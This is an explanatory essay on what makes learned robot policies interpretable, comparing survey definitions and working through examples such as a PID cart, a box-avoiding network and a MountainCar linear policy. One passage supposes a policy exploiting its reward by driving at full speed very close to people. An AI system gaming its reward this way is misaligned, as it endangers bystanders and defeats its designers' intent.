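# Interpretability in surveys of explainable AI, and what counts as an interpretable learned robot policy

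## Learned robot policies and why people want to understand them

A robot policy is the rule that maps what a robot observes to what it does next. A robot vacuum cleaner's policy might turn a bumper signal into a change of direction, while an industrial arm's might turn camera images and joint angles into motor commands. Engineers long wrote such rules by hand, and many still do. But *World Model for Robot Learning* (2026), a survey of recent work, describes a shift in state-of-the-art control from analytical controllers to models that learn the whole path from sensor data to action. These models are usually neural networks, which are functions with a very large number of adjustable values (weights), and inspecting one reveals little besides numbers. Such a policy can work well without anyone, including its makers, being able to explain how it arrives at an action.

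### The control loop

*Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) defines a robot's state as the smallest set of variables that, together with future commands, determines how the system will evolve, regardless of how it got there. For a wheeled robot crossing a warehouse, the state includes at least its position, heading and speed, and arguably those of the people and forklifts around it. A robot's sensors seldom measure the whole state, and what they do deliver is called an observation. A satellite positioning receiver, for instance, measures where a robot is but not which way it faces. An action is the command sent to the motors. A reward is a single number that scores what has just happened, perhaps positive for a delivered pallet and negative for a bump. The policy takes the state, or the observation where the state is hidden, and returns an action. Some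 policies always return the same action for the same input, while others return probabilities from which the robot's software draws an action.

In one pass of the loop, the camera and laser scanner might detect a person two metres ahead. The policy takes in the readings and outputs a command to slow to 0.3 metres per second. The motors carry out the command, and the state changes as the robot rolls forward a few centimetres and the person takes half a step. During training, the learning algorithm also receives a reward. The sensors then take new readings and the next pass begins.

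In reinforcement learning, a policy improves by trial and error. Nobody supplies the correct action. The learning algorithm tries actions, records the rewards that follow and adjusts the policy so that the rewards add up to more over time. In the standard formulation it maximises the expected value of

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where r₀ is the reward now, r₁ the reward one step later, and γ (the discount factor) a number, usually a little below 1, that makes distant rewards count for less. With γ at 0.99 and ten decisions a second, a reward ten seconds away counts for about 37 per cent of the same reward now. Rewards often arrive late, after a long run of actions, and the algorithm then has to work out which of those actions earned them.

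Imitation learning replaces the reward with demonstrations by an expert, typically a person steering the robot. *Embodied Robot Manipulation in the Era of Foundation Models* (2025) describes behaviour cloning as the most direct and widely used approach when recordings pair each situation with the expert's action. An engineer collects these pairs, picks a type of function, often a neural network, and runs an optimiser that shrinks the gap between the policy's actions and the expert's. The known weakness of behaviour cloning is that small errors accumulate. A slightly wrong turn puts the robot somewhere the expert never went, where the policy has no example to copy and is likely to err again. One remedy is to let the policy run, have the expert label the situations it reaches with the action to take, and train again on the enlarged set.

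### Designed controllers and neural policies

It helps to see what a policy looks like when a person can follow it. The proportional-integral-derivative (PID) controller, which engineers use on everything from industrial furnaces to drones, computes its command as

u = Kp × (error) + Ki × (accumulated error) + Kd × (rate of change of error)

where the error is the gap between where the system should be and where it is. The proportional term pushes back against the present gap. The integral term adds up past gaps and so removes an offset that would otherwise persist, and the derivative term damps the motion. The three multipliers, or gains, are numbers that an engineer sets.

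Gammelli and colleagues work through a version without the integral term on about the simplest moving body there is, a mass whose acceleration the controller commands directly. Picture a cart on a frictionless track that should come to rest at the centre. How it moves depends entirely on the two values

λ = −Kd/2 ± ½√(Kd² − 4Kp)

and the cart settles at the centre exactly when both have a negative real part, which requires Kp and Kd to be positive. If Kp is 4 and Kd is 1, the cart swings to and fro as it settles. Raise Kd to 4 and the swinging stops. Set Kd to zero and the cart oscillates forever. So an engineer who knows two numbers can work out with a pencil what the cart will do from any starting point. (Real systems are less obliging: tuning the gains takes work, and very large gains amplify sensor noise.)

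In *Trustworthy Conceptual Explanations for Neural Networks in Robot Decision-Making*, Sagar, Taparia and colleagues (2024) adapted AlexNet, an existing image-recognition network, for a small wheeled robot. They replaced the network's last layer with two output nodes, one for "obstacle" and one for "free", and trained it further on 175 photographs of each. Every weight in the resulting network can be inspected, but no engineer chose the weights individually for a reason, and no short calculation from them predicts what the robot will do in front of a new object.

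Learning alone does not seem to make a policy unreadable. In the linear quadratic regulator, another standard controller, the engineer decides only how heavily to penalise deviation from the target and how heavily to penalise effort, and a numerical solver computes the gains. The result is still a rule of the form "command equals minus K times the state". Sagar and colleagues likewise describe "gray-box" robot models, whose form people already understand and whose parameters are set from data. In both cases a machine found the numbers, but a person can still say what each is for. A person cannot do this for the neural policy, which also has far more numbers.

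It is less clear how much of this applies to robots in use today. Sagar and colleagues wrote in 2024 that most real-world robots were interpretable by construction, and that the few neural networks in deployed robots mostly detected objects and did not choose actions. The shift to end-to-end learning has happened first in research.

### What people hope to get from understanding

Explainable AI is the research field that developed in response to this opacity. Saulières (2026), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, describes it as a set of methods for understanding the internal mechanisms of AI models and explaining their outputs. Explainable reinforcement learning has the same aim for agents trained by reward. The survey covers more than 250 papers, some on methods for explaining an existing agent and others on building agents whose policies are readable from the start.

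*The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) gives the most useful explanation of why people want to understand a policy that already works. The usual way to score a model is to compare its predictions with the right answers, which is possible whether or not anyone can interpret the model. If people also ask for an interpretation, they must want something that the score leaves out. Lipton argues that this demand arises when the formal training objective doesn't match the real consequences of deployment.

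Lipton wrote mainly about supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples, and set reinforcement learning aside, but his diagnosis seems to fit robots at least as well. A warehouse operator can reward deliveries and penalise collisions, but it is much harder to choose a penalty for frightening staff. Gammelli and colleagues warn that reward design is difficult in practice and that optimisation can exploit a reward function in ways its designer did not want. For example, a policy that drives the robot very close to people at full speed without touching them could earn a high reward.

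Lipton lists five things that people hope interpretability will bring, and the first, trust, is the hardest to define. If trust means confidence that a model performs well, then good test results should be enough and interpretability adds nothing. Lipton also offers a more demanding sense, in which a person is comfortable handing over control. That depends on which cases the model gets wrong as well as how many. A robot that hesitates in thick dust, where a human driver would too, is easier to leave unsupervised than one that is right more often but sometimes fails in a clear, well-lit aisle. Trust can also be a feeling. *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples* (2026) suggests that people who understand how an autonomous agent reached its decisions may feel more comfortable using it. They may well, but their comfort doesn't show that the robot is safe.

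Causality is the hope that a model has learned what causes an outcome, not just what correlates with it. Lipton had scientific discovery in mind, such as the link between smoking and lung cancer. In *A Survey on Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, Glanois, Weng and colleagues (2021) apply the idea to engineering. They write that people should be able to inspect a policy before deployment and check that its decisions rest on meaningful relations, ideally causal ones, rather than spurious features.

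Sagar and colleagues wanted the small wheeled robot to avoid an orange box, and they trained its network until it classified every validation image correctly. They then described the set-up and showed the training images to 20 engineering students with at least a year's experience of training such networks, and asked what the network had learned. Many guessed that it told orange from everything else. The researchers' explanation method indicated that it was instead separating dark objects from light ones, and the box happened to be dark. Because an explanation method can be wrong, their follow-up test is stronger evidence. When they gradually changed the brightness of the box, the network's confidence changed with it. Neither the perfect validation score nor the intuition of people who train such networks had revealed this.

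The same case is relevant to transfer, Lipton's term for carrying a skill over to unfamiliar conditions. A robot that avoids dark things will presumably do badly with a pale box, or in a room full of shadows. In Lipton's own example, the problem is worse because using the model undermines its predictions. A system that predicted deaths from pneumonia rated patients with asthma as lower risk, which was accurate in the data because hospitals treated them more aggressively. If doctors had used the predictions to decide who needed urgent care, those patients would have lost the treatment that lowered their risk. Similarly, a robot trained among staff who always step out of its way might learn not to treat people as obstacles.

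Informativeness is the aim of telling a person something useful beyond the bare output. Temel (2026), in *Towards Trustworthy Autonomous Robots*, imagines a warehouse robot that stops without warning, causing a worker to collide with it. Investigators have a record of the stop command but cannot establish why the robot stopped. People who work beside a robot have a similar need for explanation before anything goes wrong, since they may not be able to predict intuitively what an unfamiliar machine will do. *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples* treats the policy as something people must be taught.

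Fairness has the weakest connection to robots so far. Lipton's examples are courts and lenders, where a model's accuracy gives little assurance that it does not discriminate by race. Glanois and colleagues extend the concern to autonomous systems in general terms. In a hypothetical robot case, a delivery robot leaves less room for wheelchair users because few appeared in its training data, and its policy's total reward would not reveal the problem.

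These aims don't all call for the same kind of understanding. Lipton points out that people's explanations of their own actions are unlikely to reveal how their brains work, yet employers still trust people to drive forklifts. On this view, an account of a decision can be informative without revealing the mechanism behind it. But checking for a spurious cue like darkness requires some knowledge of what the policy actually computes, and an account that merely sounds reasonable, as the students' guess about orange did, could make matters worse.

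### Why a policy is harder to understand than a classifier

Explanation methods were developed mostly for language and vision, where a typical task is classification, such as labelling a photograph "zebra" or "horse". A policy differs from a classifier in that its actions change its later inputs. This causes errors to accumulate in behaviour cloning, and it also limits what one can learn by reading a policy's rule. For example, the cart with Kd at zero follows a simple rule, "push towards the centre in proportion to the distance", but few people would guess from it that the cart never stops. To predict the behaviour, one has to know both the rule and how the cart moves, and then work out how they interact.

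Outputs are also often continuous. It makes sense to ask why a classifier output "zebra" rather than "horse", but usually not why a policy output 0.31 metres per second rather than 0.30. Sagar and colleagues met this problem when adapting a method that tests how sensitive a classifier is to a human concept such as stripes, because the method is not defined for continuous control signals. They had the user first mark out a region of the output space, for example "the arm moves down and to the right while the gripper is open", and then ask what drives the policy into that region. This works, but someone has to decide which regions are worth asking about.

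Robots also make too many decisions for anyone to read an explanation of each one. Temel says an autonomous robot makes hundreds of interdependent decisions per second, and argues that explaining each one in isolation misses the chain that connects them. The figure depends on what counts as a decision. In the drone that Gammelli and colleagues describe, the flight controller runs at around 200 cycles a second but the trajectory planner at only about ten, and Temel's simulated warehouse robot also decides ten times a second. Some recent policies output a short sequence of future actions at once, which lowers the count further. But even at ten decisions a second, a robot makes 36,000 an hour.

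Lipton surveyed the literature in 2016 and found that "interpretability" had no formal technical meaning, although papers freely described models as interpretable. Without a definition, people can disagree about whether the term applies to either of the robot cases. Anyone can read the undamped cart's policy, but few would correctly predict its behavior. An engineer now knows something true and useful about the box-avoiding network's policy, even though nobody can read it. What must be true of a policy for "interpretable" to describe it correctly?

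## How surveys of explainable AI define interpretability

Lipton complained in 2016 that papers called models interpretable without saying what they meant. Many authors have since defined the term, but their definitions differ. *A Comprehensive Taxonomy for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Schwalbe and Finzel, 2021) reviews more than 70 surveys of the field, most of them published between 2019 and 2021. *Explainable AI (XAI)* (Saeed and Omlin, 2021) looks for open problems in 58 papers, 50 of them surveys. Twenty-three of the 58 call for more formalism, and Saeed and Omlin list agreed definitions first under that heading. They report that researchers use different terms for the same idea and also apply the same term to different ideas.

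Much of the disagreement is over what "interpretability" describes. Some authors use it for a property of the model, others for a property of an explanation of the model, or for how well a particular person understands either one. The same robot policy can therefore be interpretable under one definition but not another, as two hypothetical policies will show.

### Two policies for one robot

Suppose an engineer has to decide how a warehouse robot sets its speed. The first candidate is a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions that ends in an action. If the nearest person is less than one metre away, the robot stops. If not, but the person is less than three metres away, it drives at 0.3 metres per second. Otherwise, it drives at 1.2 metres per second. These rules are the whole policy, so anyone with a printout of them and a distance reading can work out what the robot will do.

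The second candidate is a neural network that takes in the camera image and outputs a speed. A separate program draws a heat map (also called a saliency map), which is a copy of the image with colours showing which regions mattered most to the output. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Milani, Topin and colleagues, 2022) describes one way to compute such a map, by blurring one part of the image at a time and measuring how much the policy's output changes. When the robot slows down for a person, the map highlights the person's legs. In this example, both policies drive equally well.

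### A property of the model

Glanois and colleagues treat interpretability as a passive quality of a model and explainability as active. Explainability covers any external procedure, usually run after training, that gives insight into how the model works and decides. A decision tree is interpretable because a person can understand it by reading it. A neural network is at most explainable, however good the explanation, because understanding it requires running another program, such as one that produces a heat map, and examining the output.

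Many readers will know this distinction from a 2020 survey by Arrieta and colleagues, but *A global taxonomy of interpretable AI* (Graziani, Dutkiewicz and colleagues, 2022) credits the wording to Chromik and Schuessler. Arrieta and colleagues did not keep to the distinction themselves. Explaining is something one does, and the definition that Saeed and Omlin quote from them describes interpretability as an ability to explain something, or give its meaning, in words a person can understand.

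Even as a passive quality, interpretability depends on the observer. Glanois and colleagues note that an end user, an engineer and a legislator may find quite different things intelligible, and they mostly adopt the engineer's point of view. This is reasonable for people who want to inspect a policy before deployment, but a policy that is interpretable in this sense can still confuse warehouse staff.

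Glanois and colleagues also write that, at first sight, interpretability involves mechanistic understanding, which concerns parts and processes, while explainability mostly involves functional understanding, which concerns goals and purposes. Schwalbe and Finzel require both kinds of understanding for interpretability. A person must be able to explain the model's decisions mechanistically, individually or as a whole, and must also understand what the model is for.

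The tree passes this test easily. The network's purpose is obvious too, but the heat map tells an engineer little about its mechanism, because it shows where the relevant pixels are and not what the network does with them. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) 2.0* (Longo, Brcic and colleagues, 2023), a manifesto on the field's open problems, gives the example of an image classifier that labels a 20-year-old "young adult" while the map highlights the teeth. The map doesn't show whether the white colour mattered or the smile. The glowing legs are ambiguous in the same way, since the network may respond to the shape of legs or to dark trousers against a pale floor. Sagar and colleagues' robot avoided a box because the box was dark, which suggests that the second possibility is plausible.

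Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler (2026) tie interpretability more tightly to a model's form in *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics*. They define it as the ability to understand, or at least approximate, a model's inner workings and how it reaches its output, and they argue that this depends primarily on the model's form rather than its particular numbers. Newton's law of gravitation would be just as interpretable if the gravitational constant were 1 instead of the measured 6.67 × 10⁻¹¹. They say "primarily" because special values such as zero can make a model simpler. In the cart's controller, for instance, setting Kd to zero removes a term.

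The tree is therefore equally interpretable whether an engineer or a learning algorithm chose its thresholds, and whether or not those thresholds are any good. Changing a threshold from one metre to one centimetre would make the tree far more dangerous but no harder to read. This seems right, and it is a reason not to treat interpretability as evidence of safety. Being able to read the tree does give a reader the chance to notice the dangerous threshold.

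Gambhir and colleagues reserve "explainability" for a second step, in which someone connects the interpreted model to existing knowledge of the domain. An engineer would do this by comparing the one-metre threshold with the robot's braking distance. They hold that a model generally cannot be explainable without being interpretable, because one has to find out something about a model before relating it to anything else. Glanois and colleagues instead treat explanation as what people turn to when the model is a black box. Readers who move between the two literatures without checking the definitions will get the relation between the terms backwards.

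The physicists also apply a looser standard to the network. They count inspecting an image network's activations or gradients as a way of interpreting it, though often only a qualitative one. By that standard, a heat map presumably makes the network slightly interpretable.

### Something an explanation provides

In 2017 Doshi-Velez and Kim defined interpretability as the ability "to explain or to present in understandable terms to a human". This often-quoted definition does not specify whether the model itself must have this ability or whether a separate program can supply it.

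Nauta, Trienes and colleagues (2022), in *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*, adopt the phrase and treat interpretability and explainability as synonyms. They did so deliberately, so that their review of 312 papers introducing new methods would not leave out work that used a different vocabulary. They have company. Graziani and colleagues name six works that equate the two words and eight that separate them. (Lipton is among the eight, but elsewhere in the same article they list him with the authors who use the words interchangeably.)

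If "interpretability" and "explainability" mean the same thing, what counts as interpretable depends on the definition of "explanation". Nauta and colleagues define an explanation as a presentation, in human-understandable terms, of aspects of a model's "reasoning, functioning and/or behavior". Reasoning is how the model got from a particular input to a particular output. Functioning is its internal workings and data structures. Behaviour is how the model operates overall, which an observer can study from inputs and outputs without looking inside the model. Because of the "or", an account of behaviour alone counts as an explanation.

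Their notation makes the difference between the two policies quite clear. Let f be the model, x an input and e a method that produces explanations. Then e(f(x)) explains one decision and e(f) explains the model as a whole. For an intrinsically interpretable model, the model and the explanation method are the same, so

e = f.

The tree is a case of e = f, since the policy is its own explanation. The heat map is a case of e(f(x)), a separate explanation of a single decision. But Nauta and colleagues list both decision trees and heat maps as types of explanation, so both robots qualify.

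This breadth suits a review of evaluation methods. It is less helpful for deciding which robot policies count as interpretable, because almost any network would qualify once someone attached a heat-map program to it. However, Nauta and colleagues treat interpretability as having many facets, not as a yes-or-no property, so a network with a poor heat map would get a poor score.

Saeed and Omlin also quote a stricter idea of explanation from Arrieta and colleagues, which goes back to a 2018 survey by Guidotti and colleagues of methods for explaining black boxes. It defines an explanation as an interface between a person and a decision-maker that is both comprehensible to the person and an accurate proxy for the decision-maker. The heat map seems to fail the second requirement, because nobody can read a speed off it, so it can't stand in for the network. A small tree fitted to imitate the network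 might do better.

Graziani and colleagues sought a definition that would work across disciplines. They invited 18 experts to an online round table in April 2021, and their taxonomy covers eight fields, including law, sociology and healthcare. They started from mathematical logic, where interpreting one formal theory in another means translating it so that every theorem remains valid. By analogy, they call an AI system interpretable if someone can translate its working principles and outcomes into language humans can understand without affecting the system's validity. The designer can build this translation into the system, or an analyst can produce it after training.

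The tree translates almost word for word as "if anyone is within a metre, stop." The heat map is harder to classify. It shows a single outcome as a picture and conveys none of the working principles, and it isn't obvious what preserving validity would mean for a patch of colour. Graziani and colleagues classify saliency maps as serving explainability but not interpretability. In fact, they classify no technique that explains one decision at a time as serving interpretability, which is not entirely consistent with their text, where they recommend such techniques as the better route to it.

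They also relax the definition in some cases to allow approximations that preserve validity as far as possible. Whether an approximation gives a person understanding is disputed. Longo and colleagues describe a traditional view in philosophy that only true explanations can provide understanding, an opposing view that distorted or even false accounts can too, and intermediate views that allow some of the information to be false. In practice, an account that matches a robot's network in all but a few situations may be a fair simplification for a visitor, but it may mislead an engineer who relies on it in one of those situations.

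### A relation to a particular person

Saeed and Omlin propose that explainability provides insights to a target audience to fulfil a need, and that interpretability is the degree to which those insights make sense given what that audience knows. Neither robot is interpretable in itself under this definition, because interpretability depends on the audience. The statement "someone was 0.8 metres away and the limit is one metre" would make sense to nearly everyone in the warehouse. A picture of a person with glowing legs might too, and some people would probably understand it faster. The network with its heat map could therefore count as more interpretable than the tree.

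An explanation can make sense to its audience without being correct. Saeed and Omlin suggest asking whether explanations are consistent with the audience's knowledge, whether they make sense to the audience, whether the audience can reason from them, and whether they are reasonable for the model's decision. Only the last question comes close to testing whether an explanation is correct, and even then a heat map can look reasonable while the network is reacting to dark trousers.

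Graziani and colleagues list several earlier definitions that also depend on a person. Miller defines interpretability as the degree to which an observer can understand the cause of a decision. Tomsett and colleagues define it as the level to which an agent gains, and can use, the information that a system and its explanations provide. Taken literally, the Tomsett definition implies that a policy nobody has looked at has no interpretability, even if it is a decision tree with only two questions.

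Ideas of transparency also differ between professions. Graziani and colleagues compare transparency in AI to transparency in a car. An engineer would think of the pistons and how the parts combine into an engine, while a legislator would think of what the driver has been told about starting, stopping and steering. Both kinds of transparency are sensible to want from a robot. Longo and colleagues note that functional understanding, which is based on how outputs vary with inputs, might be enough for most users in many cases. For example, a picker who knows that the robot stops within a metre of people may never need to know how it does so.

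### Surveys of reinforcement learning

Surveys of reinforcement learning contain the same disagreements, applied to policies. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Puiutta and Veith, 2020) is the earliest of the four surveys covered here and has the most demanding definition. Puiutta and Veith began with dictionary entries for "interpret" and "explain" and concluded that interpreting involves attention to how one conveys something as well as what one conveys. They define interpretability as the ability to extract or generate explanations of a model's decisions and to present them so that non-experts understand them and can ultimately predict the model's behaviour.

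The last condition matters a great deal for robots. The undamped cart has a readable rule but behaves surprisingly, so it is interpretable under Gambhir and colleagues' definition and probably not under Puiutta and Veith's. The speed tree might also fail Puiutta and Veith's definition. Staff could surely predict the robot's speed at a given distance, but they might not foresee that it will creep along behind a slow walker for the length of an aisle because the walker never gets three metres ahead. An advantage of this definition is that asking staff to predict the robot's behaviour could prove a claim of interpretability wrong. The same test applies to the network, and a heat map of its last decision seems unlikely to help people much in predicting the next one.

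Milani and colleagues stay closer to the passive reading. They define intrinsic interpretability as constructing an understandable model directly, such as a small decision tree, and post hoc interpretability as creating an additional model to explain an existing one. But they too place the products side by side, in an illustration that explains a single game state with a saliency map, a verbal explanation and a decision-tree policy. They don't regard the three as equally good, and they report the view that saliency maps are insufficient for explaining reinforcement learning because the conclusions people draw from them are highly subjective. In the papers they surveyed, researchers usually either made up an account of the agent after seeing the map or started with an account and used the map to support it.

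The surveys also differ on what to explain. Milani and colleagues sort methods by which part of the agent each one explains. Feature importance methods explain a single action by its immediate context. A second group identifies the training experiences or parts of the task, such as the reward, that led to the present behaviour. Policy-level explanations describe behaviour over the long run. Milani and colleagues put readable tree policies under feature importance because a person can look up which features decided any action.

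Saulières would file the same tree elsewhere. The taxonomy in the 2026 survey rests on two questions, what a method explains and how it does so. The "what" is the agent's policy, a particular sequence of interactions with the environment, or a particular action in a given situation. The "how" varies with the target. For a whole policy there are four ways:

- making the policy itself interpretable
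- summarising what the agent does
- describing the task (its states, actions and dynamics) in human-readable form
- analysing the policy visually

A decision tree belongs with explanations of a whole policy, since it mainly provides a policy that people can read, and the explanation of any single action follows from that. A heat map of one camera image would count as an explanation of one action.

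Saulières calls a policy inherently understandable when it is "interpretable by its form", meaning that a person can explain each decision by looking at the policy. This is close to the physicists' definition. But Saulières admits to using "explanation" loosely, for both readable policies and explanations of opaque ones. The section on interpretable policies also includes surrogates, though it is disputed whether they count as interpretable.

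The category is also wider than its name suggests. Of the 54 works that Saulières lists as inherently understandable, 20 use hierarchical policies, in which a high-level policy chooses among low-level ones, and only 12 of those 20 focus on interpretability. One is a system by Shu and colleagues that learned to manipulate blocks in the video game Minecraft. According to Puiutta and Veith, it carries out an instruction such as "stack blue" by finding a blue block, getting it and putting it down. They call its policies and decisions inherently human-interpretable because it can access a learned skill only through a human-readable description. An observer can learn from the description what each skill is for, but not how the skill picks its next movement, so on a mechanistic reading much of the policy remains opaque.

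Glanois and colleagues handle such mixed cases better by considering each component of a reinforcement-learning system separately. They found this more informative than applying a definition of interpretability to the whole system at once, which told them little. They argue that for the whole process to be interpretable, people must be able to understand three components. The first is the inputs, meaning the observations and any other information the agent receives, along with how the agent processes them. The second is the models of the world and of what is desirable. A transition model predicts the next state from the current state and action, and a preference model, often just the reward function, describes which actions or policies are better. The third is the decision-making, which includes the policy. An approach can therefore have opaque inputs but a reward and a decision rule that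 a person can work through by hand.

Seen this way, the tree looks less interpretable. Its decision rule is very simple, but its first test uses the distance to the nearest person, which no sensor measures directly. Other software, quite possibly a neural network, must first find the people in the camera image. If it misses someone crouching behind a box, the tree will issue the command for an empty aisle, and reading the tree won't explain why. The three components also account for the undamped cart, whose rule people can read without understanding the transition model.

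The table compares the definitions. Several entries in the last column are judgements about what the wording implies, because the surveys are not always explicit.

| Source | Interpretability is… | What has the property |
|---|---|---|
| Doshi-Velez and Kim | the ability to explain or present in understandable terms to a human | left open |
| Nauta and colleagues | the same, and a synonym of explainability | the explanation, which may be the model |
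| Arrieta and colleagues | a passive characteristic: how far the model makes sense to an observer | the model |
| Glanois and colleagues | a passive quality, judged separately for inputs, world and reward models, and decision-making | each component of the model |
| Gambhir and colleagues | the ability to understand or approximate a model's inner workings | the model's form |
| Saulières | being readable in the form of the policy | the policy's form |
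| Milani and colleagues | understandability, by construction or through an added model | the model or an added model |
| Graziani and colleagues | translatability into human language with validity preserved | the system together with its translation |
| Schwalbe and Finzel | openness to mechanistic explanation, with a purpose people understand | the model in relation to a person |
| Saeed and Omlin | the degree to which insights make sense to an audience | the explanation in relation to an audience |
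| Puiutta and Veith | presenting explanations so that lay users can predict behaviour | the explanation in relation to lay users |

The tree qualifies under every row, though under the last two only if the right people understand it. The network with its heat map clearly qualifies only where interpretability can belong to an explanation. It is doubtful whether it qualifies where an approximation or a satisfied audience is enough.

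### Whether anyone needs a definition

Longo and colleagues say some researchers consider attempts to define terms like interpretability futile, impossible, counterproductive or unnecessary. They cite Krishnan's 2020 article *Against Interpretability*, Lipton, and a 2022 workshop paper in which Ehsan and Riedl ask whether the field needs "one definition to rule them all". Lipton doesn't fit this group neatly, because he also divided transparency into narrower notions, such as whether a person can simulate the model. Glanois and colleagues use those notions as working definitions.

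According to Graziani and colleagues, Rudin holds that interpretability is specific to each domain and has no general-purpose definition. This is a moderate version of the claim that interpretability is impossible to define, since it allows one definition for warehouse robots and another for medical risk scores. Graziani and colleagues' attempt at a global definition is consistent with Rudin's view, because they had to add separate entries for EU law, symbolic AI and sociology beneath the shared wording. The sociological entry requires a relationship of trust between human and machine, which no property of a decision tree can guarantee.

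A stronger objection is that a definition is unnecessary. A warehouse operator wants a robot that doesn't hit people, that treats wheelchair users properly, and whose faults someone can find when it misbehaves. The operator can state and test each of these requirements without the word "interpretable". Sagar and colleagues found out what their robot was actually avoiding without having to settle whether its network was interpretable.

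If a manufacturer advertises an interpretable robot policy, the evidence a buyer should ask for depends on what "interpretable" means. Under Nauta and colleagues' definition, a heat map would support the claim. Glanois and colleagues' definition would require a policy that engineers can read, and Puiutta and Veith's would require a study in which ordinary staff predicted what the robot would do. Unless the manufacturer chooses a definition, the buyer cannot show that the claim is false. Researchers have the same problem. Saeed and Omlin ask how anyone could determine that a new approach explains models better without a satisfying definition of interpretability, and they blame the lack of agreed definitions for the lack of an established way to evaluate results.

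Longo and colleagues conclude from the confusion that authors should, at minimum, always say what they mean by such terms. More ambitiously, they conclude that the field should define the terms once and for all, by first surveying how people already use them and then judging the candidate definitions against explicit criteria. The argument from checkable claims supports only the first conclusion, because a buyer can check a claim under any stated definition, and an inspector and a picker may have good reasons to want different definitions.

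For learned robot policies, a convention close to that of Glanois and colleagues loses the least information. It defines interpretability as the degree to which a person can understand how the policy itself turns observations into actions, and explainability as the degree to which anyone can account for the policy's behaviour by any means, including heat maps. Using one word for both would hide the difference between a robot whose rule people can read and one whose rule they can only probe from outside. The convention doesn't settle how to tell whether a person can understand a policy. A decision tree with ten thousand questions has the same form as one with two, but nobody could follow it in their head.

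## Tests of whether a person can follow a policy

If a large policy can be as hard to follow as one in an unreadable form, a test of interpretability has to look at what a person can do with a particular policy. Much of the later work uses Lipton's vocabulary. He calls a model transparent if someone understands, at least in part, how it works, and he applies the term to the whole model, its parts and the algorithm that trained it.

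Lipton calls a model simulatable if a person can take the input and the model's parameters and, in reasonable time, step through every calculation that leads to the output. A model is decomposable if each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation. It has algorithmic transparency if people understand the learning procedure well enough to say, for instance, that training will settle on a single solution. Lipton adds that humans have none of these properties.

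### A policy with nine numbers

MountainCar is a standard exercise in reinforcement learning. A car sits in a valley and has to reach a flag on the right-hand hill, but its engine is too weak to drive straight up, so it must roll back and forth to gather speed. The policy observes the car's position p, which runs from −1.2 on the left to 0.6 on the right, with the valley floor near −0.5 and the flag at 0.5. It also observes the velocity v, which is positive when the car rolls right and never exceeds 0.07 in either direction. Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, print a linear policy for this task. It computes three scores:

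- push left: 0.969p − 30.830v + 0.575
- no push: −0.205p + 22.592v − 0.63
- push right: −0.763p + 8.237v + 0.054

The car takes the action with the highest score. Suppose it is at −0.5 and rolling right at 0.01. The score for pushing left is −0.4845 − 0.3083 + 0.575, or about −0.22. The other two scores are −0.30 and 0.52, so the car pushes right. If it is rolling left at 0.03 instead, the scores are 1.02, −1.21 and 0.19, so it pushes left. Each decision takes six multiplications, six additions and two comparisons. Most people could do these with a pencil in a few minutes, so the policy is simulatable.

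Working out decisions one at a time doesn't reveal the general rule, but a little algebra does. Pushing left and pushing right tie when

0.969p − 30.830v + 0.575 = −0.763p + 8.237v + 0.054,

which gives v = 0.0443p + 0.0133. At p = −0.5 the switch comes at a velocity of about −0.009. So near the valley floor the car pushes left if it is already rolling left faster than 0.009, and otherwise it nearly always pushes right. ("No push" wins there only above 0.067, close to the speed limit.) Put roughly, the car pushes the way it is going, as a child does on a swing.

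The rough version has exceptions. The switching velocity rises with position, so high on the left slope the car starts pushing right while it is still rolling slowly left, and on the right slope it starts pushing left while still rolling slowly right. Past a position of about 0.41, just short of the flag, "push right" doesn't have the highest score at any velocity. Someone can learn this from the formulas before the car moves, but whether it stops the car from reaching the flag also depends on the hill and on how fast the car arrives.

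The policy is less decomposable than one might expect. Its inputs are easy to understand, but a single weight has no meaning of its own, because only the differences between scores affect the action. For example, velocity has a weight of −30.830 in the score for pushing left, but this does not show that velocity counts heavily against pushing left. Adding 30.830v to all three scores removes velocity from that formula without changing any decision. The difference between two weights is meaningful. Lipton gives a related warning about linear models, in which the association between vaccination and flu risk can be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes indicators of old age, infancy or immune deficiency.

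The linear policies of Kohler and colleagues are only partly algorithmically transparent. They were obtained by distillation, which means training a simpler policy to copy the actions of a more complex one, in this case a neural network. This step uses a standard regression, which provably has a single best answer for a fixed set of examples. The reinforcement learning that produced the network has no comparable guarantee. This matters little to someone who only wants to know what the finished policy will do, but more to an operator who wants to know whether the procedure will work again when retraining the policy on a new hill.

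### Total size and work per decision

Walker2d, another common exercise, is a simulated two-legged robot with 17 inputs and six outputs, one for each motor. A linear policy of the same form has 17 × 6 = 102 weights and six offsets, so one decision takes 102 multiplications and 102 additions. At ten seconds per operation, a person would need 34 minutes to work out one set of commands, which the simulated robot replaces after 0.008 seconds. MountainCar's whole policy can be drawn on a sheet of graph paper, with position on one axis and velocity on the other, but nobody can draw the equivalent chart for 17 inputs.

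Now suppose a decision tree seven tests deep controls the same robot. The tree can have up to 127 tests and 128 endpoints, but no decision takes more than seven tests. Each endpoint lists six motor commands, so a full printout would contain nearly 900 numbers, about eight times as many as the linear policy. A person could therefore run the tree by hand far more easily than the linear policy, but would find it much harder to read in full.

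Lipton noted that a tree's size can grow much faster than the path from its root to an endpoint, and suggested that simulatability might take two forms, one based on the total size of the model and the other on the computation behind a single output. Kohler and colleagues approximate the first with a policy's size in bytes and the second with its running time. Which form matters depends on the person's task. An investigator who wants to know why the robot stumbled at a particular moment needs to follow the seven tests that led to that action, while an inspector who has to approve the robot beforehand needs to consider every endpoint it might reach.

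Lipton concludes that linear models, rule-based systems and decision trees are not intrinsically interpretable. If they are large enough, they can be less transparent than a compact neural network. For example, a network for MountainCar could have two layers of two units, where each unit computes a weighted sum and replaces any negative result with zero. It would have 14 weights and seven offsets, and a patient person could run it by hand. The units in the middle would have no obvious meaning, so the network would do poorly on decomposability, but it would surely be more simulatable than a linear policy with 102 weights.

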